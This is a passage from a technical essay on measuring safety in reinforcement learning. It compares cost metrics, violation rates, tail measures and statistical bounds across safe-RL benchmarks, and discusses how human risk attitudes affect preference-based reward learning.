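With a threshold of 25, the last three would count as safe. Wagner and colleagues set themselves a standard that none of the five methods meets, including their own. SB-TRPO had at least one violation in 32% of episodes, and those episodes must have averaged about 56 violations each to give an overall average of 18. TRPO-Lagrangian has almost the same cost return, but its violations were concentrated in fewer episodes, averaging about 81 in each. The average cost return does not show this difference, which is one reason some researchers also measure the worst episodes or runs of consecutive violations.

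SB-TRPO was the better compromise on this task, since it made real progress with far fewer violations than CUP. C-TRPO's negative return means that the robot moved away from its goals more than towards them, even though C-TRPO looks safest. In videos of the similar Car Goal task, Wagner and colleagues saw C-TRPO and CPO keep the robot out of the area containing the goals and hazards. On easier tasks, SB-TRPO came close to the hard standard, with no violations in 99% of episodes in Car Circle and 98% in Swimmer Velocity.

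Wagner and colleagues also report a "safe reward", which is the average return after replacing the return of every violating episode with 0. This replacement lowers the score when an episode's return is positive but raises it when the return is negative. In the table, for example, C-TRPO has a return of −2.5 but a safe reward of −2.2.

Wagner and colleagues retrained four of the algorithms with a limit of 15 to test the effect of a positive limit. The average limit allowed a few violations per episode, and in Swimmer Velocity the share of CPO's episodes with no violation fell from 99% to 0.1%. They conclude that on the easier tasks a positive limit makes policies much less safe without substantially improving their rewards.

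Their figures for Car Circle don't fully support this. With a limit of 15 instead of 0, CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11, which is higher than SB-TRPO's 7.5. Safety got worse, and C-TRPO's share of episodes with no violations fell from 97% to 69%. But with a limit of 0, these two algorithms had barely learned to drive round the circle. A positive limit can evidently be useful in training even where it would be a poor definition of safety. Researchers could train with whatever limit works and still report how many episodes had no violations.

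The two groups also disagreed about when safety matters. Ray and colleagues wanted agents to be safe while they learn, and recommended counting costs over all of training. They acknowledged that standard algorithms that learn only from fresh experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. Wagner and colleagues considered only the policy eventually used, and assumed that training happens in a simulator or another setting where mistakes do no harm.

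### Grazes and crashes

Both the budget and the hard constraint depend on costs of 0 or 1, which don't record how serious a violation was. The simulator has more information than this. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation gives the cost of a hazard as a constant times

radius − distance from the centre

so the cost grows as the robot goes deeper. However, the benchmark tasks in Safety Gym use only 0 and 1. In the program that builds them, *engine.py*, a setting that is on by default makes every cost either 1 or 0 for each step.

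Suppose a hazard has a radius of 0.3 and the constant is 1. One robot spends three steps just inside the edge, at distances of 0.29, 0.28 and 0.29 from the centre. Another spends three steps at the centre. Their total costs are 0.04 and 0.90 under the graded formula, but each has three violations under the binary cost. A robot that passes just outside the edge has a cost of zero on either measure.

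Costs based on speed limits lose the same kind of information, because an ant moving slightly faster than 2.62 and one moving at twice that speed both get a cost of 1. The cost may also not show the type of danger. Ray and colleagues combined all the costs in their experiments into one signal, so a step in which the robot was inside a hazard and also hitting a vase still counted as 1.

Counting time steps also makes duration a proxy for severity, which is sometimes misleading. A robot that drives through a hazard twice as fast has half as many violations because it spends half as many steps inside. A vase can add a violation at every step while it slides, so a single knock may count several times.

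Binary costs can also make learning harder. Wagner and colleagues suggest they are part of the reason no algorithm came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. The agent receives a signal only when it touches a hazard, so most updates contain little information about near misses.

With a graded cost, the designer would have to decide how much worse a deep entry is than a shallow one, and then choose a new threshold. Under the formula above, each step at the centre of the hazard has a cost of 0.3, so a threshold of 25 would allow 83 steps there. It would also allow a robot to spend the whole episode just inside the edge, where the cost is 0.01 per step and 10 in total.

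The binary count can also conflict with what people want. Someone comparing two clips might well prefer a robot that leans gently against a pillar for 20 steps to one that hits it at full speed and bounces off after one step, even though the first robot commits 20 violations and the second commits only one. If an agent learned this preference accurately and acted on it, its violation count would go up.

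## From raw counts to a safety score

Each test episode produces a list of costs, one per time step, and researchers have to reduce thousands of these lists to a few comparable numbers. The method matters because an average can hide how violations are distributed across episodes. Suppose two policies each act for 1,000 steps per episode. Policy A takes 20 unsafe steps in every episode, while Policy B takes none in 90% of its episodes and 200 in the other 10%. Both have an average cost return of 20, so both pass the usual threshold of 25.

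### Scoring a finished policy

Let Cᵢ be the total cost of episode i, Tᵢ its length in steps, N the number of test episodes and d the cost threshold. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

| Score | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost return | (1/N) Σ Cᵢ | 20 | 20 |
| Episodic cost rate | (1/N) Σ Cᵢ/Tᵢ | 2% | 2% |
| Violating-episode rate | (1/N) Σ 1[Cᵢ > 0] | 100% | 10% |
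| Over-threshold rate | (1/N) Σ 1[Cᵢ > d] | 0% | 10% |
| CVaR at 10% | average of the largest tenth of the Cᵢ | 20 | 200 |

The policies have the same average cost return and cost rate, but A's violating-episode rate is ten times B's, and B's CVaR is ten times A's. The appropriate score depends on how harm builds up. If any contact with a hazard could injure somebody, B is better because nine in ten of its episodes have no violations. If the danger comes from long exposure, as with an overheating motor, A is better.

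The average cost return can also depend on how the test was run. Some algorithms in the OmniSafe library stop an episode when its cost passes the limit, and Ji and colleagues note that this is why some of their reported costs are exactly 25.00. These figures don't show how many more violations the policy might have committed if the episode had continued.

The episodic cost rate makes episodes of different lengths comparable, but it also makes the safety score depend on episode length. In a gridworld where lava ends the episode, an agent that falls in on its fifth step has a cost rate of 20%, while one that falls in on its hundredth step has a rate of 1%, even though each fell in once.

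The violating-episode rate counts an episode with one step in a hazard the same as an episode with 200. It is usually shortened to "violation rate", which is ambiguous. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses the term for the share of test episodes with any violation, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) for the share of training episodes that breach the constraint, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) for the share of time steps with a cost. Policy A's violation rate would be 100%, 0% or 2% under these definitions, respectively. The ADRC paper also reports a violation magnitude, the average excess over the threshold in the episodes that breach it. For policy B, this is 175.

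### The worst tenth of episodes

Real experiments have produced policies much like Policy B. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest cost returns. On Push level 1 with the Point robot, their own algorithm, OQ-SAC, had an average cost return of 20 across all episodes and 204 across the ten worst. Those ten are enough to produce the overall average, so the other 90 must have been almost free of violations. The robot also achieved nothing, with an average return of −0.1.

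Established algorithms showed the same pattern. On Goal level 1, CPO had an average cost of 19, within the threshold, but its worst tenth averaged 139. Across three navigation tasks and five standard algorithms, the worst-tenth average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the threshold, and no policy had a worst-tenth average below 25.

Stricter constraints did not help on these tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of constraint on Goal level 1, including two that penalised the worst episodes directly. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while the worst-tenth average stayed above about 130. In the Velocity tasks, by contrast, several methods achieved a high return and a safe worst tenth. For example, OQ-SAC's two-legged cheetah had a return of 2,868 and no violations in the reported figures. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst episodes are controllable when a policy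 can reliably produce safe and successful episodes, which were common in the Velocity tasks and rare in navigation. They acknowledge that the type of task and the pattern of costs changed together, so the experiments can't separate their effects.

CVaR can also miss unsafe behavior. It ignores episodes outside the worst tenth, so Policy B could start committing 15 violations in each of its clean episodes without changing its score. It also averages the episodes within that tenth, so nine with a cost of 10 and one with a cost of 150 give a score of 24, which passes.

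### Violations during training

All the scores so far describe a finished policy. The total cost rate covers training instead:

total cost rate = total cost during training / total number of training steps

Ray and colleagues preferred this rate to the total cost because it allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths, but they admitted that a much longer run could "average away" early harm. For example, 100,000 unsafe steps in the first million give a rate of 10%. If the next nine million steps are all safe, the rate falls to 1%.

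*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported both rates for several algorithms, with five training runs each. In one task a cart balances a pole without letting it swing too fast, and in another a four-legged ant runs under a speed limit.

| Algorithm | Pole, finished | Pole, training | Ant, finished | Ant, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
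| TD3, no constraint | 12.89% | 20.01% | 95.34% | 62.56% |
| Recovery RL | 0.10% | 16.63% | 15.10% | 8.25% |
| Lagrangian | 0.03% | 9.05% | 27.17% | 8.01% |
| USL | 0.00% | 1.77% | 0.63% | 0.63% |

Recovery RL hands control to a separate, cautious policy when it predicts danger. Its finished pole-balancer was almost perfectly safe, but it committed nearly as many violations during training as the algorithm with no constraint. By contrast, the Lagrangian method's finished policy for the ant exceeded the speed limit more than three times as often as the ant had on average during training, probably because an ant that has barely learned to walk can't move fast enough to break the limit. USL, Zhang and colleagues' own method, which corrects each unsafe action before the robot carries it out, did well both during and after training.

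Researchers also report cost regret, but they use the term for different quantities. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, define it as total training cost divided by training steps, which is the total cost rate again. In mathematical work, regret usually means the accumulated excess over a limit. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) distinguishes two versions. Written for costs, with J(πₖ) as the expected cost return of the policy used in training episode k, they are

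cancelling regret = Σ (J(πₖ) − d)

hard regret = Σ max(0, J(πₖ) − d)

Suppose d is 25 and the agent uses a policy with an expected cost of 50 in one episode and a policy with no cost in the next. The cancelling regret is 25 − 25 = 0, while the hard regret is 25. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) object that nobody would call the zero result safe in practice, since a careful episode does not undo the harm in a dangerous one. They proved that their algorithm's hard regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. Training for four times as many episodes therefore roughly doubles the bound on the total excess and halves the bound per episode.

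Even hard regret uses each policy's expected cost. An agent that used policy B in every training episode would have zero hard regret, because B's expected cost is 20, but it would still commit 200 violations in every tenth episode.

None of these measures depends on the order of the unsafe steps within an episode. Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) does, and its purpose is to separate prolonged violations from brief ones during training. If Lᵢ is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in episode i, then

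EMCC = E[Lᵢ]

which researchers can estimate by averaging Lᵢ over episodes. Suppose that in each episode of 1,000 steps, one robot clips 20 separate hazards for a single step each, while another gets stuck in one hazard for 15 steps. Their cost rates are 2% and 1.5%, so the robot that gets stuck ranks as safer. Their EMCCs are 1 and 15, which reverses the order. For a hazard such as a fire, the EMCC ranking seems the more sensible one.

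The averages don't determine the EMCC of policies A and B, which could be anywhere from 1 to 20 for A and from 0.1 to 20 for B. EMCC also does not reflect how many long runs there are, so getting stuck ten times for 15 steps each scores the same as getting stuck once for 15 steps. A robot can also halve its longest run by wobbling out of the hazard for one step in the middle.

### Normalised costs

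To combine tasks with different typical costs, researchers divide each cost by a reference value, but they choose different references. In their main comparison of algorithms for Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues divide by the cost threshold, so 1.00 means exactly at the limit. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses the costs of TRPO trained without a constraint. Zhan and colleagues divide their training costs by PPO's. Ray and colleagues do the same for the cost rate, but for the finished policy they compare only the excess over the threshold:

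max(0, J − d) / (J of PPO − d)

Here J is a policy's average cost return. The formula assumes that PPO exceeds the threshold. Suppose an algorithm has an average cost of 40 on a task where PPO's is 200 and the threshold is 25. Its normalised cost is 1.6 relative to the threshold and 0.2 relative to PPO, and its normalised excess is 15/175, or about 0.09. A reader who sees only 0.09 might well assume the policy is safe, even though its average cost is 60% above the threshold. A score relative to an unconstrained algorithm also improves if that algorithm gets more dangerous.

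The ranking can also change depending on whether violations are measured during training or in the finished policy. In Ray and colleagues' averages over 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate during training, at 0.245 times PPO's rate, compared with 0.265 for TRPO-Lagrangian. But TRPO-Lagrangian had a slightly smaller excess at the end. With three training runs per environment, both differences are too small to mean much.

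### Safety together with task success

As with the idle agents in the gridworlds, a low violation count is hard to interpret without a measure of task success. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 97 simulated tasks for a robot arm that follows written instructions. Each task has at least one safe solution and a more direct but unsafe one. In one task, the arm must move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle leans on the can. If the arm simply moves the can, it completes the task, but the bottle falls.

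For each attempt, S is 1 if the robot completes the task and V is 1 if it violates the safety condition. Luo and colleagues report four averages over all attempts:

- the success rate, the average of S;
- the violation rate, the average of V;
- the safe success rate, the average of S(1 − V);
- the unsafe success rate, the average of SV.

They tested four robot policies, with 30 attempts per task and policy. From the first, second and fourth averages one can work out how often each combination occurred under the ordinary instructions:

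| | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 9.84% | 23.90% |
| Task not completed | 20.50% | 45.76% |

The robots completed the task in 33.74% of attempts, but about 71% of those completions were unsafe. A benchmark that recorded only success would have counted all of these completions as good, while one that recorded only violations would have scored safe completions the same as the 20.50% of attempts in which the robot caused no harm but failed the task.

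GR00T's results show why this matters for rankings. On the tasks that test whether the robot leaves objects in a stable position, GR00T had the lowest violation rate of the four policies, 39.33%. But it completed only 10.62% of all attempts, and Luo and colleagues suspect that it often failed before it could have left anything unstable. Its safe success rate was 2.20%. Cosmos3 had more violations in the stability tasks but a safe success rate of 15.05%, nearly seven times as high.

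The unsafe success rate can mislead in the same way. It fell from 23.90% to 16.11% when Luo and colleagues added a description of the specific hazard to the instructions, but the robots had become worse at the tasks. Safe successes also fell, from 9.84% to 5.91%, and the overall violation rate rose slightly.

Luo and colleagues also compared their automatic checks with the judgements of people who watched 240 of the attempts on video. The people agreed with about 96% of the violations that the program flagged, and the program flagged about 99% of those that the people saw. This is good evidence that the count is accurate, but it doesn't show that the people would have chosen the same definition of a violation, because they could all refer to the safety requirement while watching.

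Another approach is to combine success and safety into one measure. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as a failure if the agent misses its goal or its total cost exceeds the threshold, and reports the share of episodes without a failure. An agent can't improve this score by ending its episodes early or standing still. If policies A and B always completed their tasks, A would score 100% and B 90%. But a score of 90% doesn't distinguish a policy that exceeds the cost threshold in a tenth of episodes from one that stays within it but misses its goal in a tenth of them, so success and safety still need to be reported separately.

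### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a researcher runs a policy for 20 episodes and sees no violation. The policy might be perfectly safe, or the researcher might have been lucky. If each episode independently has a probability p of containing a violation, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Policy B has a p of 10%, so its chance of 20 episodes without a violation is 12%.

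The usual upper bound on p is the value at which a clean test would have happened only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the bound as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. After 100 it is 3%. To show with 95% confidence that violations occur in fewer than one episode in 1,000, a researcher needs about 3,000 clean episodes.

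When some episodes fail, GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives an exact bound on the failure probability p for any number of failures. With k failures in n episodes, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. With no failures and 90% confidence, 45 episodes are enough to show that p is below 5%. They reject the usual bell-curve approximation because it is unreliable when p is close to 0, as it should be for a safe policy.

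The bounds require independent episodes. The time steps within an episode are not independent, so 100 episodes of 1,000 steps can't be treated as 100,000 trials. In a gridworld with a fixed map, no randomness and a policy that always picks the same action in the same cell, 100 episodes are one episode repeated 100 times. Real robots have a milder form of this problem because trials may share a setup or an operator, as *Physical AI* points out. In the SafeStage experiments, the ten attempts in each group used the same arrangement of objects, so 30 attempts covered only three scenes.

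According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% success rate takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same number applies to violating-episode rates of 40% and 30%.

### Three to five training runs

More test episodes give a better estimate of one trained policy's safety, but they don't show what would happen if the researcher repeated the training. Training starts from random network weights and involves random exploration, so the same algorithm can produce a safe policy with one random seed and a dangerous one with another. The reliability of claims about an algorithm therefore depends on the number of seeds, which is often only three to five.

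The standard 95% confidence interval for a mean is

mean ± t × s/√n

where n is the number of seeds, s the standard deviation between them and t a factor that is larger for small samples. The interval extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean with three seeds, 1.2 with five, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with twenty. This fits what Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, found when they built a faster set of simulated safety tasks and measured how the intervals changed as they added seeds. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and Tomilin and colleagues settled on ten.

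Tetteh and Fleming's results for Push level 1 are very uncertain because they come from only three seeds. SAC-Lagrangian had a worst-tenth average of 76, with an interval of roughly 21 to 131 based on the spread between seeds, so it is slightly uncertain whether the true value exceeds 25. OQ-SAC's figure was 204, but its seeds varied so much that the interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a cost. The formula for these intervals assumes a bell-shaped distribution, and three runs are too few to check this. OQ-SAC looks much worse than SAC-Lagrangian on this task, but three seeds aren't enough to establish that it is.

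Large differences can be detected with fewer seeds. In OmniSafe's Velocity task for the ant, unconstrained PPO had a cost return of 958, with a spread of 134, so a few seeds are enough to show that it doesn't stay below 25. A single run is enough to prove that an algorithm can produce an unsafe policy.

The reverse claim, that an algorithm reliably produces safe policies, needs far more evidence. The bound for clean tests applies to training runs as well as episodes. If three out of three runs produce a safe policy, the chance that the next run produces an unsafe one could be as high as 63%. With five safe runs, it could be as high as 45%. Tetteh and Fleming trained OQ-SAC five times on a walking task. Four of the policies kept the worst-tenth average below 25, and the fifth reached 28.3. If they had done only three of those runs, chosen at random, there is a 40% chance that all three policies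 would have been safe.

### Searching for rare failures

Random episodes are inefficient for finding rare failures. Suppose a robot fails only when two hazards leave a narrow gap in front of the goal, which happens in one layout in 1,000. A test of 100 random layouts has a 90% chance of missing this failure. A researcher who can control the layout could instead start from layouts that produced near misses, move the hazards a little at a time, and keep the changes that bring the robot closer to a violation.

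*ROBOGATE* (2026) applies a related idea to robots that grasp objects. It describes each test by its configuration and concentrates sampling around the failure boundary, the set of configurations in which the robot succeeds half the time. Tests far from this boundary are less informative, because the robot nearly always succeeds on one side and nearly always fails on the other. The resulting model predicts the probability of failure for any configuration. The method suits failures that depend strongly on the configuration, since a robot that fails in 5% of attempts whatever the configuration has no such boundary.

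GS and colleagues also add errors of increasing size to the agent's observations and actions, and calculate a separate bound on the failure rate for each combination of error sizes. This shows how much disturbance a policy can tolerate. But each bound has its own chance of being wrong, so if a researcher tests 100 combinations at 90% confidence, on average up to ten of the bounds could be too low.

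A search for failures tests dangerous conditions more often than they normally occur, so the researcher has to correct for the difference to get a violation rate. Suppose a narrow gap occurs in 0.1% of ordinary layouts, but the search uses it in 10% of its tests. In 100 tests, a robot meets the gap ten times and fails five times, a raw failure rate of 5%. Since the search made the gap 100 times as common, each failure counts as one hundredth of a failure, and the estimated rate in ordinary use is 0.05%, or one episode in 2,000.

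ROBOGATE requires zero collisions, among other criteria, before a robot can be deployed. How much passing this requirement shows about safety depends on how the tests were chosen. A robot that collides in 1% of ordinary episodes has an 82% chance of completing 20 random ones without a collision. Zero collisions in 20 configurations near the failure boundary would be much stronger evidence of safety.

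## How risk aversion enters human comparisons

A violation count records what the agent did, but the agent can learn how much caution a person wants only from that person's comparisons. In the route example, the short route saves 4 steps but has a 5% chance of a slip that reduces the return by h. Someone who compares average returns takes the long route only if h exceeds 80. A risk-averse person takes the long route at a lower h, and researchers have several models that explain why.

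### Utility, tail averages and prospect theory

In the oldest model, each return x has a utility u(x) and the person maximises average utility. A risk-averse person has a concave u, so each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before. The average return that this person gives up for certainty is their risk premium, and *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off* points out that insurance companies exploit it. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) describes exponential utility functions as widely used in finance, neuroscience and control. With u(x) = −e^(−0.05x), a person takes the long route once h exceeds about 34.

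The same function gives strange results for larger losses. This person would accept a certain loss of 140 to avoid a 5% chance of losing 200, which is an average loss of 10. A little risk aversion over moderate stakes implies an unrealistic amount over large ones, which *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) cites as a general weakness of utility models.

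Singh and colleagues instead model people with tail measures such as CVaR, the average over a set fraction of the worst outcomes. Someone who judges each route by its worst 42% of runs treats the 5% chance of slipping as a 12% chance, because every slip falls within that 42% and 5/42 is about 0.12. This person also takes the long route once h exceeds about 34.

CVaR is a coherent risk measure. Every such measure equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions, so it can also describe someone who doesn't know the odds. In a well-known experiment, people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. No utility function explains this, because both urns offer the same prizes. Someone watching a robot usually doesn't know the odds either, because nobody has told them that the chance of a slip is 5%.

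Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) changes both the outcomes and the probabilities. It measures each outcome x as a gain or loss from a reference point, such as what the person expected, and gives it the value

v(x) = x^α for gains, and −λ(−x)^η for losses

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated the exponents α and η at 0.88 and the loss weight λ at 2.25, and *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) still gives these as typical values. A loss therefore weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Because the exponents are below 1, each additional unit of gain or loss matters less, which encourages caution over gains and gambling to avoid losses.

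The weighting function changes the probabilities. One common version, which Tung and colleagues use, is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

With γ below 1, w overweights rare events and underweights likely ones. When several losses are possible, w applies to cumulative probabilities, so the weight of a loss is w(the chance of a loss at least this bad) minus w(the chance of a worse one).

### The weighting of a 5% slip

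Probability weighting alone can change the choice of route. Take the reference point to be 46, the return of the short route without a slip. The long route is then a certain loss of 4, and the short route is a 5% chance of losing h. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of the weighting parameter for losses is 0.69, which gives

w(0.05) = exp(−(2.996)^0.69) = exp(−2.132) ≈ 0.12

(They estimated it for a slightly different formula, which gives 0.11.) A person who weights the slip this way takes the long route once 0.12h exceeds 4, at an h of about 34.

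Adding CPT's value function changes this threshold by an amount that depends on the reference point. With the reference point at 46, the threshold rises to about 45, because the exponent of 0.88 makes large losses seem smaller. Loss aversion has no effect, since both routes involve only losses. If the person instead expected the long route, the reference point is 42, and the short route becomes a 95% chance of gaining 4 and a 5% chance of losing h − 4. Loss aversion now matters, and the threshold falls to about 19. The agent can't observe which reference point the person has in mind.

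Suppose that h is 60 and the person uses probability weighting alone. They choose the long route, since 0.12 × 60 is about 7, more than the 4 extra steps. A learner that assumes expected utility, with the return itself as the utility, can explain this choice only by estimating h at 80 or more. If the person's answers are noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the learner also fits how often they choose each route. With the right β and enough answers, it estimates h at about 142, since 5% of 142 equals the person's weighted loss of 7.1.

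The error causes trouble when the agent meets a different risk. Suppose that in another part of the grid the short route has a 50% chance of a slip and the safe route takes 35 extra steps. The person weights 50% as 46%, so they count the risk of a slip as a loss of about 28 and take the short route. A learner with an h of 80 computes an expected loss of 40 and takes the safe route.

The learner never slips, while the person's own choice leads to a violation in half of the episodes, so a benchmark that counts violations would rank the learner above the person. But the learner overestimates h by 20 and uses 35 steps to avoid an average loss of 30. A second learner with the correct h of 60 would take the short route, get a higher true return and commit more violations.

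This example depends on why the person is cautious. The other two models can explain the same choice at 5% but lead to a different choice at 50%:

| How the person judges routes | Takes the long route if h exceeds | h = 60, 50% slip, 35-step detour |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 80 | Short route |
| Concave utility, as above | 34 | Detour |
| Worst 42% of runs | 34 | Detour |
| Probability weighting | 34 | Short route |

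If the person has a concave utility or uses a tail measure, they would want the detour too, so the learner's wrong estimate happens to produce the right choice. Distinguishing these three kinds of caution would require questions about routes with different chances of a slip, because no number of questions about the 5% slip would separate them.

It is also unclear whether the agent should copy the weighting. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a bias that a robot should predict in its human partner. On that view, an agent acting for someone with an h of 60 should arguably take the short route at 5%, since the average loss is only 3. But if the extra caution is part of what the person wants, the agent should take the long route. The person's comparisons can't distinguish these two cases, because they are the same in both.

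### Learning from synthetic risk-averse annotators

Tung and colleagues tested how much a learner gains by modelling the distortion. They simulated a robot among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. The robot had seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and the simulator ran each one 50 times per scene with random variation. Five features describe each run: the smallest distance to a pedestrian, how far the robot made pedestrians deviate, its progress, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions. The true reward is a weighted sum of these features.

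Synthetic annotators compared pairs of actions. One judged them by average reward, another used cumulative prospect theory (CPT) with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values, and a third used a stronger version of CPT that weights a 5% chance as if it were about 18%. Tung and colleagues trained two learners on each annotator's answers. One assumed expected utility, and the other estimated the reward weights and the CPT parameters together.

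Each learner's score was its regret in new scenes, meaning the value lost, by the annotator's own standard, when the learner picks the action. With the CPT annotators, the CPT learner had much lower regret than the expected-utility learner, and its regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons. With the annotator that used averages, the expected-utility learner did better, because the CPT learner had extra parameters to estimate for no benefit.

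These results, which Tung and colleagues call preliminary, involved no human subjects. The CPT learner also had an advantage it would not have with real people, because its formula was exactly the one that produced the answers. Tung and colleagues reported regret but not how often each learner's choices led to collisions, and in the route example the learner with the worse estimate had fewer violations.

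Some evidence on violations comes from agents that optimise a CPT objective directly. Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, trained agents to cross a grid where an ordinary cell costs 1 and four obstacles cost 10, 20, 30 and 40. Each move had a 10% chance of going astray. These are the average numbers of visits to each obstacle per run, over 100 runs:

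| Cost of the obstacle | CPT-SARSA | CPT-Actor-Critic | Q-learning (average cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.87 | 29.82 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 1.42 | 4.55 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Risk aversion probably explains little of this very large difference. An agent that was good at minimising average cost would be unlikely to enter a cell with a cost of 10 nearly 30 times in one trip, so the Q-learning agent was probably badly trained. The CPT algorithms also try each action several times during training and continue from the resulting state with the lowest cost, which ordinary Q-learning doesn't do. Ramasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the CPT agents behave more like a human user, but they did not compare the agents with any human users.

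### Comparisons of single outcomes

Tung and colleagues' annotators evaluated the whole range of outcomes of each action. In most experiments with people, the person sees only one recorded clip of each behaviour, which does not show what else could have happened.

In *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023) call an agent risk-aligned if it acts according to its user's attitude to risk. They designed simple gridworld experiments to test for this and applied them to the agent of Christiano and colleagues, which learns from human comparisons of pairs of short clips. They argue that comparisons structured this way may contain no information about risk. The agent's learning algorithm also doesn't explicitly account for risk, so it would need changes even if the comparisons were informative.

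The route example has only three kinds of clip: the short route without a slip, with a return of 46; the long route, with 42; and the short route with a slip, with 46 − h. Someone who judges clips by what happened ranks them in that order whenever h is above 4. They therefore give the same answers when h is 5 as when h is 500, although someone who compares averages would want the long route only when h is 500.

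The person's mistakes can reveal a little more about h. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β at 0.1, the person would wrongly prefer the slip to the long route 0.37% of the time if h is 60, and 0.05% of the time if h is 80. Detecting this difference would take thousands of answers to the same question, and if 10% of answers were random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they would hide it. Even knowing h exactly would not show whether the person treats a 5% chance of slipping as if it were 12%, because in every clip the slip has either happened or not, so the person never has to decide how much a 5% chance matters.

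In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues give a similar proof using a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to lose 10 or win r. The gamble has the better average only if r is above 10. But for any positive r, someone who compares outcomes without error prefers the win to the safe action and the safe action to the loss. A learned reward with r at 9 therefore fits the answers as well as one with r at 11, even though the safe action is better on average at 9 and the gamble is better at 11.

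The problem is smaller if people judge the decision instead of the outcome. A viewer who knows that the short route is slippery might reject it even in a clip where nothing went wrong. Similarly, in Knox and colleagues' regret model, a clip's score depends on how well its actions turn out on average, so luck makes no difference. Their example compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash, and in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The second clip has the lower sum of rewards because only the scrape has been penalized so far. Most people would presumably still prefer it, despite its additional violations, because it shows safer driving.

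Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is worded in the interface. Experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) support this. Changing the interface and people's training significantly shifted their answers towards a chosen preference model, without any attempt to change what they wanted. A researcher could therefore instruct people to judge decisions, though people would need to know the odds to do it well.

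Another remedy is to show many outcomes of each behaviour. This takes many runs when the danger is rare. There is a 36% chance that 20 runs of the short route will contain no slip, and an 8% chance that 50 runs will contain none. Researchers can also state the probability, but only if they know it.

### Risk objectives in RA-PbRL

An algorithm can combine ordinary comparisons with a risk-averse objective that the designer supplies. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) studies this for agents that learn only from comparisons of complete episodes. The annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on the difference between the two episodes' returns. The risk aversion therefore comes from the agent's objective, and the designer sets its strength.

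Zhao and colleagues consider a static and a nested objective. The static objective applies a risk measure such as CVaR once, to the distribution of whole-episode returns. The nested objective applies the measure at every step, working backwards from the end of the episode, so each state's value is already adjusted for the risk in everything that can follow it. The nested version is easier to compute step by step but harder to interpret.

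One of their examples shows that the two can disagree. An episode passes through one of two middle states, each with a 50% chance. These are the possible total returns under two policies:

| Policy | Through the first middle state | Through the second middle state |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4 (90%) or 0.3 (10%) | 0.7 (90%) or 0.6 (10%) |
| Y | 0.7 (90%) or 0.3 (10%) | 0.4 (90%) or 0.6 (10%) |

Both policies have the same distribution of outcomes over whole episodes, with 0.4 and 0.7 each occurring 45% of the time and 0.3 and 0.6 each occurring 5% of the time. The static CVaR at 50% is therefore 0.39 for both. The nested version first averages the worst half of the outcomes after each middle state, which gives 0.38 and 0.68 for policy X, and 0.62 and 0.40 for policy Y. Taking the worst half again at the start leaves 0.38 for X and 0.40 for Y, so Y scores higher under the nested objective. As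 Zhao and colleagues point out, people's comparisons of the two policies would be identical, so we can't tell from them which objective the person would endorse.

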